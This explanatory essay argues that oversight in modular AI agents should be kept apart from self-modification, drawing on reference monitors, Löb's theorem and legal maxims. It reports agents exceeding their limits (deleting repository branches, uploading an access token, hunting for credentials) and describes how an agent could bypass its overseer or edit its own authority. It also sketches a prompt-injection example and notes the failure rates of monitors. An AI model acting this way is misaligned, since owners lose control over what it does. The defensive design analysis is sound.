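# Separating Oversight from Self-Modification in Modular AI Agents

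## Modular agents, overseers and authority

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as reading files, writing and running code, sending messages, and spending money. Many agents have several parts with different jobs, and often one part checks the others. Separating oversight from self-modification is a design rule for such agents. Under this rule, neither the supervising part nor the parts it supervises can change the terms of the supervision.

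A language model by itself generates text and stores nothing between calls. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a persistent loop. On each pass, a surrounding program gives the model its goal, the recent history and any stored notes. The model proposes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the history. Unlike older software, which follows steps a programmer wrote in advance, an agent works out its steps as it goes. Nobody can inspect those steps beforehand, so much of the control has to happen when the agent acts.

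Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent's configuration at time $t$ as a pair, $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold around the model. The scaffold, $\Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$, consists of prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing, scheduling and safety constraints.

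A module is a part of an agent with its own task and permissions, such as a planner, a coder or a mail tool. Some modules are ordinary programs. Others are sub-agents, which are additional model loops that the main loop starts and assigns a job. Designers split agents up partly to contain faults. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes how a planner may invent a nonsensical step, but the router that passes calls to tools rejects any call that has the wrong form or falls outside the policy. Splitting an agent up also adds integration work, since every tool interface needs maintenance and a version history.

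This containment depends on proposing an action and performing it in separate steps. *Agentao* (2026) describes a software framework for running agents. The framework turns each proposed tool call into a record with an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments and data for permission checks before executing it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) bases a reference model for company systems on the same separation, but the model is conceptual and comes with no measurements. The overseer, which is the module or mechanism that allows, refuses or stops what other modules do, acts between proposal and execution.

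Overseers range from a few lines of pattern matching to a second language model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses both. Fixed rules settle some requests immediately, and in "auto mode" a separate model, the classifier, judges most of the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company built this mode because users approved 93% of permission prompts and many had stopped reading them closely.

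### The office agent

An agent that does clerical work for a small firm might have a planner, a coder, a mail module and an overseer. The overseer reads a policy file and writes a log. The firm's owner, a human, is not part of the agent. She gives it tasks, wrote the policy file, and can read the log.

She asks it to send every supplier a statement for March. The planner breaks the job into steps and asks the coder for a program that builds the statements from the accounts file. The coder writes the program and requests permission to run it. The overseer checks the request against the policy, allows it and logs the decision. The planner then passes eleven statements to the mail module, which requests permission to send eleven messages. Ten go to addresses on the policy's list of suppliers, but the eleventh goes to a new address, so the overseer refuses that message and logs the refusal. The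 planner reports the refusal to the owner, who can decide whether to add the address to the list.

Computer security already has terms for most of these ideas. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, uses "principals" for entities that can be responsible for a statement or request, including both people and computer systems. For agents, a principal is a person, program or model that can hold authority and to which an observer can attribute an act. The owner and each module are principals. If the log recorded only that "the agent" had tried to mail a stranger, the owner could not tell whether the planner, the coder or the mail module had made the request.

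Lampson uses "policy" for a user's informal description of security needs, for example, that only an employee, his superiors and personnel staff may see his salary. In an agent, the word means only the written rules the overseer uses to make its decisions. The owner may write rules that don't match her needs, and an overseer that applies them perfectly will then reproduce her mistake.

### Authority and ability

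A module's ability is what it can work out or carry out once it has permission, while its authority is what it may bring about. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, a police officer has the authority to make arrests, whereas a chess program's skill in judging positions is a competency and gives it no power over anyone. Foster applies the same distinction to software. An agent's ability to send an email or delete a database does not authorise it to do so in pursuit of every goal. He deliberately leaves authority out of his formal description of an agent because it belongs to the relation between the agent and its principal, not to the agent's internal state. Studying a module, however closely, will therefore not settle what it may do.

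In the office agent the two come apart in every row:

| Part | Ability | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Draft any instruction to any module | Read the owner's tasks and call the coder and the mail module |
| Coder | Write a program for nearly any purpose | Read the accounts, write files in a working folder and run programs there, without network access |
| Mail module | Write and send a message to any address | Send to colleagues and to suppliers on the list |
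| Overseer | Read requests and compare them with the policy | Allow, refuse or stop requests, and add lines to the log |

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives authority a form that permits exact comparison. Let $q$ be a request for an action with real consequences, and let $q \models A$ mean that the request satisfies every condition of the authority $A$. Authority $A$ is contained in authority $B$, written $A \preceq B$, when $A$ is no more permissive than $B$ in any respect. Containment then implies

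$$\{q : q \models A\} \subseteq \{q : q \models B\},$$

so that every request which passes under $A$ also passes under $B$. Some pairs are not comparable at all. A mail module that may write to fifty suppliers but attach nothing, and one that may write to five and attach anything, are each broader than the other in one respect. In Shajari's scheme the principal declares a ceiling, and the authority in force at any moment has to stay inside it. Evidence about the agent can raise or lower that authority under the ceiling, but only the principal or another authorised process can raise the ceiling.

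An agent's authority can therefore change without any change in its abilities. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose owner cleared it to trade alone after tests in ordinary markets. A sudden market disruption makes those tests less reliable as evidence, so the system lowers the agent's limits or requires human approval, even though its model, tools and credentials have not changed. Shajari tested the scheme only on trading scenarios with a simulated broker. This is weak evidence that it would work as a product, but it does not affect the definitions.

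The reverse also happens, most likely in the coder. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own helper function for sending email and so bypasses the mail tool that its overseer controls. If the coder in the office did this, and the overseer checked only requests from the mail module, the supplier list would not restrict the coder's emails. The table denies the coder network access for this reason, and the denial has to hold however the coder writes its program. Rules that match the wording of a command are weak here. Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permission rules warns that a rule against a shell command does not match the same program in another form, and recommends a sandbox, which limits what running code can reach.

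### Ordinary acts and changes of authority

Sending a statement to a listed supplier is an ordinary act, but adding a supplier to the list changes the mail module's authority, because the module may then send statements to someone it could not before. In Lampson's model of access control, a guard (the reference monitor) checks each operation on a protected object, and changing who may access the object is one of those operations. So a system has to decide who may change access, just as it decides who may read or write. Under what Lampson calls a discretionary policy, the owner of a resource makes its rules. Under a mandatory policy, the system fixes most of the rules, or only a few administrators can change them.

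Approving a single action and changing the rules for future actions can look almost alike. When Claude Code asks permission to run a shell command, the user can answer "Yes", which approves that one command, or "Yes, and don't ask again", which writes a new rule into a settings file. The rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository.

Likewise, the coder uses the same skill and tool to rewrite a report as to rewrite the policy file. Claude Code's designers dealt with this by treating some locations differently. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, ordinary edits in the working folder go through without review, but a write to a "protected path" goes to the classifier even when an existing rule would allow it. The folder that holds Claude Code's project settings is one such path.

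Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own code, instructions, memory, weights or permissions. Ren and colleagues distinguish these lasting changes from temporary task state, such as an intermediate plan, which the agent discards when the task ends. Much self-modification does not change an agent's authority. If the office agent's planner saves a note that one supplier prefers spreadsheets, it changes the agent's memory but not what the agent may do. If the planner saves the supplier's new address in the policy file, it changes what the mail module may do.

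### What belongs to the overseer

The overseer's boundary has to include more than the program that answers yes or no, because an agent that could not change that program could still control its answers in several other ways.

The policy is the obvious addition, since whoever edits the supplier list decides which messages pass. The inputs to each decision matter as much. Anthropic's engineers designed the auto mode classifier to read only the user's messages and the bare tool calls, leaving out the agent's own prose and the output of its tools. They reasoned that an agent can generate persuasive excuses for a bad action, and in their tests the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it saw the fuller transcript. The classifier can also lose information it needs. If a user tells Claude Code in conversation not to publish any code, the classifier will block attempts to do so, but it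 finds that limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear if the program later shortens the conversation to save space. The documentation tells users to write a rule if they need a guarantee.

The log belongs inside the boundary because the owner relies on it to find out what happened, and in some designs the overseer relies on it too. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from writing to its session transcripts but not from reading them.

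The last part is a list of who may change any of this, including who may switch the overseer off. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all its checks. The user's own settings, an administrator's settings or a command-line option can start a session in that mode, but a settings file inside the project, where the agent works, cannot. In the office agent, only the owner is on the list.

### The principle

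Under the principle, neither the overseer nor the modules it regulates can alter the overseer. The overseer here includes its code, policy, inputs, log and list of authorised editors.

The condition on regulated modules rules out more than edits to the policy file. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that the policy engine in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs as a library inside the agent's own process, where other code can rewrite the policy in memory, skip the check, or call a tool directly. The criticism comes from the makers of a rival system, but it follows from how programs share memory, whether or not their system is better. An agent could also alter its oversight by operating the controls meant for its user, so Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own terminal window.

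The other half is easier to overlook because an overseer seems to be on the owner's side. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a governance layer is itself automation, with its own agents that perform privileged actions on customers' data. The system it describes puts those internal actions under a separate set of policies and accepts them only from callers whose credentials identify them as internal agents. The office overseer has no internal agents, but it could still go wrong by itself. Suppose it refuses the same new supplier ten times, infers that the list is out of date, and adds the address. Even if the inference is correct, the overseer has widened the set of things it may allow without the agreement of any other principal. Separation of duties, which requires two principals for a sensitive act, would prevent this.

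Neither half prevents the owner from editing the policy, replacing the overseer or shutting the agent down. "Cannot" is also stronger than "should not" or "usually does not". Claude Code's default rules block the agent from modifying its own permission configuration, but where the classifier enforces that rule, enforcement depends on a model's judgement. At launch, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The sample is small and mixes many kinds of overreach, so the figure does not estimate how often the classifier would allow permission edits. It does illustrate the difference between an overseer that will probably refuse a write to its own rules and a system in which that write fails whoever attempts it.

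### Trouble without malice

None of this assumes a hostile agent. Lampson's reasons why a system departs from its owners' intentions are mostly ordinary: people make mistakes, programs have errors, someone translates a broad policy badly into detailed rules, or the owners change their minds. Anthropic's internal incident log includes similar cases. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third met a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, in which the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved. An overeager planner blocked by the supplier list could treat the list as an obstacle to getting the statements out. Anthropic's analysis of causes also includes a model with goals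 of its own, which it had not seen in practice when it launched auto mode, but the defence in every case is to block the action.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something an agent will read, such as an email, web page or file, so that the agent's model acts on it as if a principal had given the order. Foster explains that this works because an agent interprets outside content with the same machinery it uses for instructions, and nothing in the structure of its input separates observations from commands. A supplier's invoice might contain a line telling the reader to forward the accounts file and then approve the sender's address. A planner that obeys this line is following an attacker's orders, even though nobody has broken into the computer and every program runs as written. An overseer that reads the same invoice before deciding is vulnerable to the same attack.

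Optimisation pressure arises when developers, or the agent itself, keep whatever changes raise a score. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as an update that turns signals from the agent's own runs into lasting changes to its weights or scaffold. Since their scaffold includes safety constraints, the definition allows an update to change those constraints too. If the office agent's score is the number of statements delivered, each refusal lowers it and a looser supplier list raises it, so a search over possible changes will tend to loosen the list even if no module has that goal. The survey traces the general concern to Orseau and Ring's 2011 theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own reward.

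An agent can drift gradually without any single bad step. The planner's notes pile up, the owner answers "don't ask again" when she is busy, someone installs a newer model, and after some months the agent is no longer the one she tested. *Layered Mutability* (2026) argues that for regulated firms, a certificate of compliance from the day of deployment means little if the agent can silently change what it bases its decisions on. It proposes that review keep pace with the deepest layer that is still changing, so an agent that rewrites its memory every day needs a daily memory check, and one that updates its weights needs outside validation of the weights.

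## Why an overseer should not be able to change its own authority

The office overseer that adds a supplier to its own list after ten refusals may be right about that supplier, and about most others. The argument against letting it edit the list therefore has to hold even for an overseer whose changes are usually good. That argument concerns how far a limit can restrain an overseer that can edit it, how long mistakes last, who judges them, and what a system can prove about itself. The point about proof has little bearing on the overseers that companies run today, so the argument rests mainly on the other three.

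### Limits that their holder can edit

Suppose the policy lets the overseer allow messages only to addresses on the supplier list, but the overseer can also edit the list. It can then allow a message to any address by adding that address first, so the list slows it down a little but no longer rules any address out. The owner has to rely on the overseer's behavior to stop messages to strangers, which she wrote the list to avoid.

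The US Supreme Court raised the same problem about legislatures in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule cites in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012). The Court asked what purpose written limits on power serve if the people they are meant to restrain may exceed them at any time.

A limit that an agent can edit still holds if the agent would have stayed within it anyway. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true of idealised agents. Their agents choose actions by expected utility, a number for how well the likely results serve the agent's goals, and can rewrite those goals. The paper concludes that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current goals. An agent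 that judged the future by its later goals could gain by adopting goals that are easy to satisfy, whereas an agent that uses its current goals would count the same change as a loss.

Both conditions are hard to meet for an overseer built on a language model, which has no written utility function to inspect. "Harmless" is also relative to the goals the agent starts with, so if the developer got those goals wrong, the agent will preserve the mistake.

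*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses a similar question about properties in general. In the paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. The paper sketches a proof for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the actions it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan has the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects the score, the two plans score equally, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

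The result does not rule out the edit, because an agent with no preference either way could still make it. The assumption about rewards also fails in ordinary settings, such as when a firm pays for computing time and an agent can save money by changing its internal workings. For agents that choose one action at a time, Demski and colleagues must also assume that the agent's separate choices fit together well. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

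Even an overseer disposed to obey may not stay that way. If it can edit the list that defines its authority, one successful prompt injection can change the rules for every later message. Logging the edits helps, because an owner who sees each change can reverse it, but this protection depends on the overseer being unable to edit the log.

### How long a mistake lasts

An overseer with good goals will still make mistakes, even when no one is attacking it. The power to edit its own authority changes how much harm a mistake can do. The following arithmetic uses invented numbers to give a rough idea of the difference.

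Suppose an overseer makes $N = 1000$ decisions and has a chance $p = 0.001$ of wrongly widening its authority at each one. Assume that errors are independent, that $p$ is constant, and that nobody detects or reverses an error. If each error lasts for only one decision, and the next decision starts again from the owner's policy, the expected number of decisions made under too much authority is $Np = 1$.

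If errors persist, decision $k$ is made under too much authority whenever at least one error has occurred at or before it. The chance of no error in $k$ decisions is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one is $1-(1-p)^k$. Adding these chances over all the decisions gives the expected number:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = N - \frac{(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]}{p}.$$

With these values $(0.999)^{1000} \approx 0.3677$, and the sum is $1000 - 999 \times 0.6323 \approx 368$. The overseer is as careful as before, but it makes about 368 decisions with too much authority instead of one.

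The count varies widely around this average. In about 37% of such runs no error occurs and the count is zero, while in the rest it averages about 580. The expected count is higher in longer runs, reaching about 9,000 over 10,000 decisions, compared with 10 if errors lapse.

Detection changes the figure a great deal. Suppose the owner restores her original policy at regular intervals, without even looking for errors:

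| When a mistaken widening ends | Expected decisions under too much authority, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At once | 1 |
| Owner restores the policy every 10 decisions | about 5 |
| Owner restores the policy every 100 decisions | about 49 |
| Never | about 368 |

The count measures exposure rather than harm, since a wrongly listed address does no damage until a module sends it something. Treating errors as independent is also a generous simplification, because one misleading invoice may cause several in a row. If errors cluster while their average rate stays the same, fewer runs contain an error and the expected count falls, but the affected runs are no shorter.

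A defender of the self-editing overseer could reply that an overseer able to widen its authority can also notice and undo its mistakes. If it reversed a mistaken widening with probability 0.01 at each later decision, the 368 would drop to about 83. The strength of this reply depends on how well an overseer can find its own errors.

### Judging one's own cause

An overseer that reviews a change to its own authority is judging itself, which lawyers have long distrusted. The Latin maxim is *nemo iudex in sua causa*, "no one should be judge in his own cause." Orth (2023) quotes a version of it from the *Corpus Juris Civilis*, a compilation of Roman law. Vermeule names *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610) as the leading precedent in English common law. A college of physicians could fine or imprison people who practised without its licence, and it apparently kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Coke objected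 that this made the college's officers "judges, ministers, and parties" at the same time.

James Madison applied the maxim to legislatures in *Federalist 10* (1787), one of the essays written to win support for the US Constitution. He wrote that a man may not judge his own cause because his interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably ...". He thought a group was even less fit than a single man to be both judge and party, as a legislative majority is when it votes on laws in its own favour.

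An overseer collects no fines, so Madison's reason does not carry over directly. It can acquire something like an interest if developers keep whichever version draws the fewest complaints, since that rewards leniency. But applying the maxim to software stretches it further than Madison did, and Vermeule points out that Madison had already stretched it from judges to legislators and from direct to indirect interests.

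The better reason for applying it to an overseer is that the overseer's errors and its checks on those errors come from the same source. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that when a system evaluates itself, anything that distorts the system also distorts the evaluation. By this argument, self-evaluation is reliable only if the evaluator is trivially independent of what it measures, as a thermostat is of a room, or if the two fail independently. Suppose the office overseer accepts a forged letterhead and adds the address on it to the list. When the same model later reviews the addition, it reads the same letterhead and will probably accept it again. The 0.01 chance of self-correction may therefore be too high.

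Sawaf also makes a stronger claim, that self-governance is not governance at all, just as a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing. This is an argument about the meaning of a word, and the paper has no measurements of how often a self-checking overseer goes wrong. Modules that share a model have correlated failures, but not identical ones, and a model that rechecks its work does sometimes find a mistake. Self-review therefore provides some evidence, but less than review by someone else does.

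Vermeule calls the maxim a misleading half-truth because public law constantly violates it. In many places legislators draw their own districts and set their own pay, and each Supreme Court justice rules on requests that he or she step aside. Some of this is unavoidable. He quotes Jeremy Waldron's observation that, unless appeals go on forever, some person or institution always has the last word and so rules on the acceptability of its own view. Under a court doctrine that Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity*, a judge with a disqualifying interest may hear a case if virtually every other available judge has the same interest and nobody could otherwise hear it.

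Agents also face the regress of who judges the judge. If the overseer may not widen its own authority, the owner decides whether to widen it, and nobody in the office reviews the owner. Separation still leaves one party judging its own case, but that party is the person whose needs the policy is supposed to express. The rule of necessity, which lets a judge with a personal interest hear a case when no other judge is available, does not justify letting the overseer decide, because the owner is available.

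### What a system can prove about itself

An overseer might avoid biased or correlated judgement by approving a change to itself only after proving in formal logic that the changed version will never allow a forbidden act. Such a proof does not depend on the overseer's interests or on how it interprets a document. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what the overseer can prove.

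Let $T$ be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules from which a program can derive statements mechanically. Assume it is strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic and to talk about its own proofs. Write $\Box P$ for the statement "$T$ proves $P$", and $T \vdash P$ for the fact that $T$ does prove $P$. It would be convenient if $T$ could prove $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$, meaning that whatever $T$ proves is true. Löb's theorem is

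$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

$T$ can prove "if $T$ can prove $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can already prove $P$. If $T$ could prove this for $0 = 1$, for example, it could also prove $0 = 1$, and its proofs would not show that anything is true. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that the statements it proves are true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, ran into this limit when they modelled agents that approve the construction of similar agents. Suppose a parent acts only on what it can prove in $T$ and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The parent cannot check each of the successor's decisions in advance, because a successor worth building will face situations the parent has not foreseen. It needs a general argument that the successor's acts will be safe because the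 successor acts only when $T$ proves that the act is safe, and whatever $T$ proves is true. But Löb's theorem prevents the parent from proving in $T$ that whatever $T$ proves is true. The parent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, whose reliability $T$ can prove. But that successor can only approve one weaker still, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways around it, which they regarded as a partial solution.

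The obstacle does not affect current overseers, which match patterns or ask a model for a judgement rather than prove anything. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An overseer can conclude that a change is 99% likely to be safe without claiming that everything it can prove is true. The theorem also does not prevent proofs of particular facts. For example, $T$ may well be able to prove that a certain program contains no instruction that writes to the policy file, without proving its own soundness.

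The theorem also applies to an outside checker, which cannot prove in its own formal system that the system is sound in general. The theorem supports only the narrow conclusion that an agent relying on proof alone cannot use the most direct argument to give blanket approval to a successor as strong as itself.

An overseer could instead rely on tests to justify a new version of itself. To show with 95% confidence that the new version wrongly widens its authority less than once in a thousand decisions, the overseer would need it to pass 2,995 independent test decisions without an error, since $0.999^{2995}$ is just under 0.05. The test cases would also have to resemble real decisions. This is possible, and Löb's theorem does not prevent it. But passing would be weak evidence if the overseer chose the cases or set the pass mark, because its blind spots would then affect both the test and the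 new version.

### Discretion and scope

Vermeule concludes from his attack on the maxim that it is never enough to point out that someone would be judge in his own cause. A designer also has to ask whether the conflict is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. In the office the conflict is avoidable, because there is an owner. The serious objections to separation are therefore about the harm it might do, and much of the answer to them depends on the difference between using discretion within a scope and changing the scope.

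An overseer's scope is the set of requests that the policy permits it to allow. Its discretion is its freedom to allow or refuse requests within that set. Suppose the owner's rule lets the overseer allow a plain message to an unlisted address if a colleague has already corresponded with that address. The overseer may misjudge whether an old email counts as correspondence, but its decision covers only that message, and the same rule applies to the next request. Adding the address to the list would change the scope, so in the terms of the earlier arithmetic, a mistake would persist instead of lapsing at once.

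The overseer may know best, since it sees every request and the owner sees almost none, but that does not justify letting it approve changes to its own scope. Vermeule argues that lawmakers reasonably give up some impartiality for goods such as expertise. He cites James Landis, who in 1938 defended government agencies that both bring and decide cases, because he thought judges lacked the agencies' expertise and were slow to adjust to the demands of the day. This is a good argument for giving a knowledgeable overseer wide discretion and for letting it propose changes of scope with its evidence attached, such as the ten refused messages. If it also approved those changes, it would resemble Sawaf's example of a brilliant auditor on the payroll of the firm being audited, whose findings nobody outside can rely on as independent.

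The main weakness of requiring the overseer to propose changes to its authority is that the owner has to review them. Many users of Claude Code stopped reading its permission prompts closely, and an owner who receives forty proposals a day will probably do the same. Separation would then hardly exist in practice. It works best when proposals are rare, which is a reason to give the overseer broad discretion from the start.

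An overseer can respond quickly to an emergency without changing its own authority if the owner has written an emergency rule in advance, with its conditions and an expiry time. Vermeule recalls Alexander Hamilton's defence of the president's power to pardon treason. A well-timed offer of pardon may restore peace during a rebellion, but the moment may pass before the legislature can meet, and Hamilton warned that the "loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." Speed matters even more for agents, which act much faster than rebellions unfold. But a president who issues such a pardon uses a power the Constitution already granted and leaves the Constitution unchanged. Most emergencies call for refusing or stopping things anyway, and the policy can leave the overseer free to do that at any moment.

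Some unforeseen emergencies will still call for more authority than the overseer has. It then has to wait for the owner, and sometimes the wait will do more damage than widening its authority would have done. Whether to accept that loss depends on how often such emergencies arise compared with mistaken changes to the overseer's authority. An owner would have to estimate this for her own agent.

As suppliers move and staff leave, the list goes out of date. Under separation, the owner can still change it through a procedure that has its own safeguards, but this adds delay. The delay matters more when an entry needs to be removed than when one needs to be added, because the planner reports a refusal to the owner if an entry is missing, while nothing fails and nobody complains if the list still includes a firm that stopped supplying the office months ago. An overseer that notices the old entry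 can use its discretion to refuse to act on it and tell the owner, without editing the list.

The distinction is clear when the policy consists of lists and numbers, but it blurs when the policy contains words that need interpreting. Suppose the owner had written "send statements only to suppliers" and attached no list. In January the overseer, a language model, applies "suppliers" to firms the office has paid. By June it includes subcontractors of those firms, and by autumn anyone who has sent a quotation. Each interpretation is defensible and the policy file has not changed, but the overseer has widened the policy's scope.

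Courts face this problem because in many legal systems judges have the final say on the limits of their own powers. In one of Vermeule's examples, *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), the US Attorney General had certified that a federal employee was acting within the scope of his employment when he allegedly injured someone. The certificate would have protected him from the lawsuit, and the question was whether a court could review it. The Supreme Court invoked the maxim as a reason not to leave the decision to the Attorney General alone. Vermeule thinks this use of the maxim was strained, since at most she was favouring other federal employees. But the case illustrates how much power an official can have by deciding what a boundary means, even without being able to move it.

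Reinterpretation builds up only if something carries it from one decision to the next. If the overseer reads the policy afresh for every request and keeps no notes, a one-off misreading does not make the same misreading more likely later. If it consults its own past rulings, each ruling works as a rule, so the owner should treat the file of rulings as part of the policy and keep it out of the overseer's control. Even without notes, a model that consistently misunderstands a word in the policy, such as "suppliers", will repeat the error at every decision, although nobody has edited anything. The owner can reduce that risk by replacing the word with a list of suppliers, which leaves less to interpret but goes out of date sooner.

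## The reference monitor: checking every action from outside

A supplier list limits the mail module only if a program checks every message against it and the modules can't alter or bypass that program. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. It checks every access, is tamperproof, and is small enough to verify.

### The user who is already inside

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea of the reference monitor for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer that held both secret and unclassified data. At the time, the Air Force guarded the building, protected the communication lines, and cleared every user for the most secret data on the machine. These measures kept outsiders away but did nothing to stop a user with legitimate access from writing a program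 to take over the operating system, the software that runs all the other programs and also enforced security. Anderson's panel called this person the malicious user. Existing systems could not stop him because their designers had expected only accidents.

The panel also doubted that testing could show a system to be secure. Every known attempt by teams of specialists to break into such systems had succeeded. Anderson noted that a failed attempt would not have proved much, since a team cannot show that it has found every flaw. The panel therefore wanted a mechanism that people could check completely.

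In Anderson's model, subjects such as users and programs act on objects such as files, programs and devices. A reference monitor checks each attempted access against a list of what that subject may do to that object, for example read, write or execute. Anderson set three requirements for any hardware or software that does this job. It must be tamperproof. It must always be invoked, so that no program can reach an object without passing the check. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

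Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not meet the requirements for a reference monitor either. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and it was not tamperproof, since several teams had already broken into it.

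Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, concluded from such cases that any programs that escape the check become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. Anderson therefore applied the check to the operating system as well, so that a service routine working for a user would have only that user's permissions. An office overseer that checked the modules' requests but not its own internal actions would have the same weakness as GCOS III.

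The office coder is more like the malicious user than an intruder, since it has legitimate access and writes programs, though it doesn't need to be malicious. Anderson's panel chose the term "malicious user" partly to avoid arguments about motives, because the defence is the same for a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee.

### What one request passes through

Suppose the mail module has a March statement ready for a paper merchant on the supplier list. The module cannot send the statement, because it has no network access and does not have the mail server password. A small program called the executor has the password and sends only what the overseer has approved.

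The module first writes a request in a fixed form, with fields for the operation, recipient, text and attached file, so the overseer doesn't have to interpret a sentence describing the action.

Next, the overseer determines which module sent the request. The operating system gives each module its own connection to the overseer, so the overseer can identify the module by its connection and ignore any name written in the request. If it relied on the name, the coder could send mail by signing its requests as the mail module.

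The overseer then looks up the policy for the mail module, which requires the recipient to be a colleague or a supplier on the list. The merchant's address is on the list, so the overseer allows the request. If no rule had permitted the request, the overseer would have refused it, as it did with the eleventh statement.

The approval covers one message with one attachment. The overseer computes a digest of the attachment and passes it to the executor with the request. A digest is a short value that in practice changes whenever any byte of the file changes. The executor computes the digest again just before sending. If the mail module has meanwhile replaced the statement with the whole accounts file, the digests differ and the executor sends nothing.

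Before the message goes out, the overseer logs the module, the request, the rule and the decision. The executor then logs the result. If the disk is full and the overseer cannot write its entry, it refuses the request. Otherwise a module could fill the disk and then act without a record. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) adds the policy version to the record. Its design issues a signed receipt for each action that identifies the exact rules behind the decision, so an auditor can repeat the decision later and compare the results. Without the version, an owner who has edited the policy several times cannot tell whether the overseer broke the rules or followed an older set.

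### Keeping every piece out of reach

The requirement that the monitor be tamperproof extends to everything the decision depends on. Anderson drew up permissions as a matrix, with subjects in the rows and objects in the columns. For the office, the part that protects the overseer could look like this:

| | Overseer's program | Policy file | Log | Mail password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, mail module | none | none | none | none |
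| Overseer | run | read | add lines | none |
| Executor | none | none | add lines | use |
| Owner | replace | read and change | read | replace |

The overseer runs as a separate process under its own user account, because code that shares a process with the modules also shares memory with them. The modules can send it requests but cannot alter it or restart it with different settings.

The overseer can read the policy file but cannot change it. The operating system enforces this limit, so it holds even if a bug or a misleading invoice leads the overseer to attempt a change. On many operating systems, a program that can write to a folder can replace even files it cannot edit, so the overseer must not have write access to the folder either.

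Which of the overseer's inputs need protection depends on the policy. The overseer has to consult the mail archive to apply the rule about addresses that a colleague has already corresponded with, and a module that can write to the archive can fake that correspondence. A rule that applies only during office hours likewise depends on the clock. Whenever the owner adds a condition to the policy, she has to ask who can change the information it relies on.

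The overseer can add lines to the log but cannot edit existing ones. A faulty overseer could therefore write a false line, but it could not delete the record of an earlier mistake.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base consists of all the parts of a system whose failure could break its security policy. In the office, it includes the overseer, the executor, the operating system that enforces the matrix, and the hardware. The planner, the coder and the mail module are outside it. If the mail module goes wrong, it may send the merchant a statement with errors, but it cannot send one to a stranger. The owner can therefore replace the model behind the mail module without rechecking her security, but a change to the executor requires careful review.

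Anderson's concept assumes, among other things, that users are correctly identified, the machine is physically protected, and the hardware works. Someone who stole the owner's password could rewrite the policy even if every check worked as designed.

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder listed design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Three of them apply directly to a reference monitor. One is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that errors which open unwanted paths do not show up in normal use, because ordinary users do not try improper paths. Finding these errors requires reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there is little code.

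Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser, who proposed it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should have been refused, which may go unnoticed.

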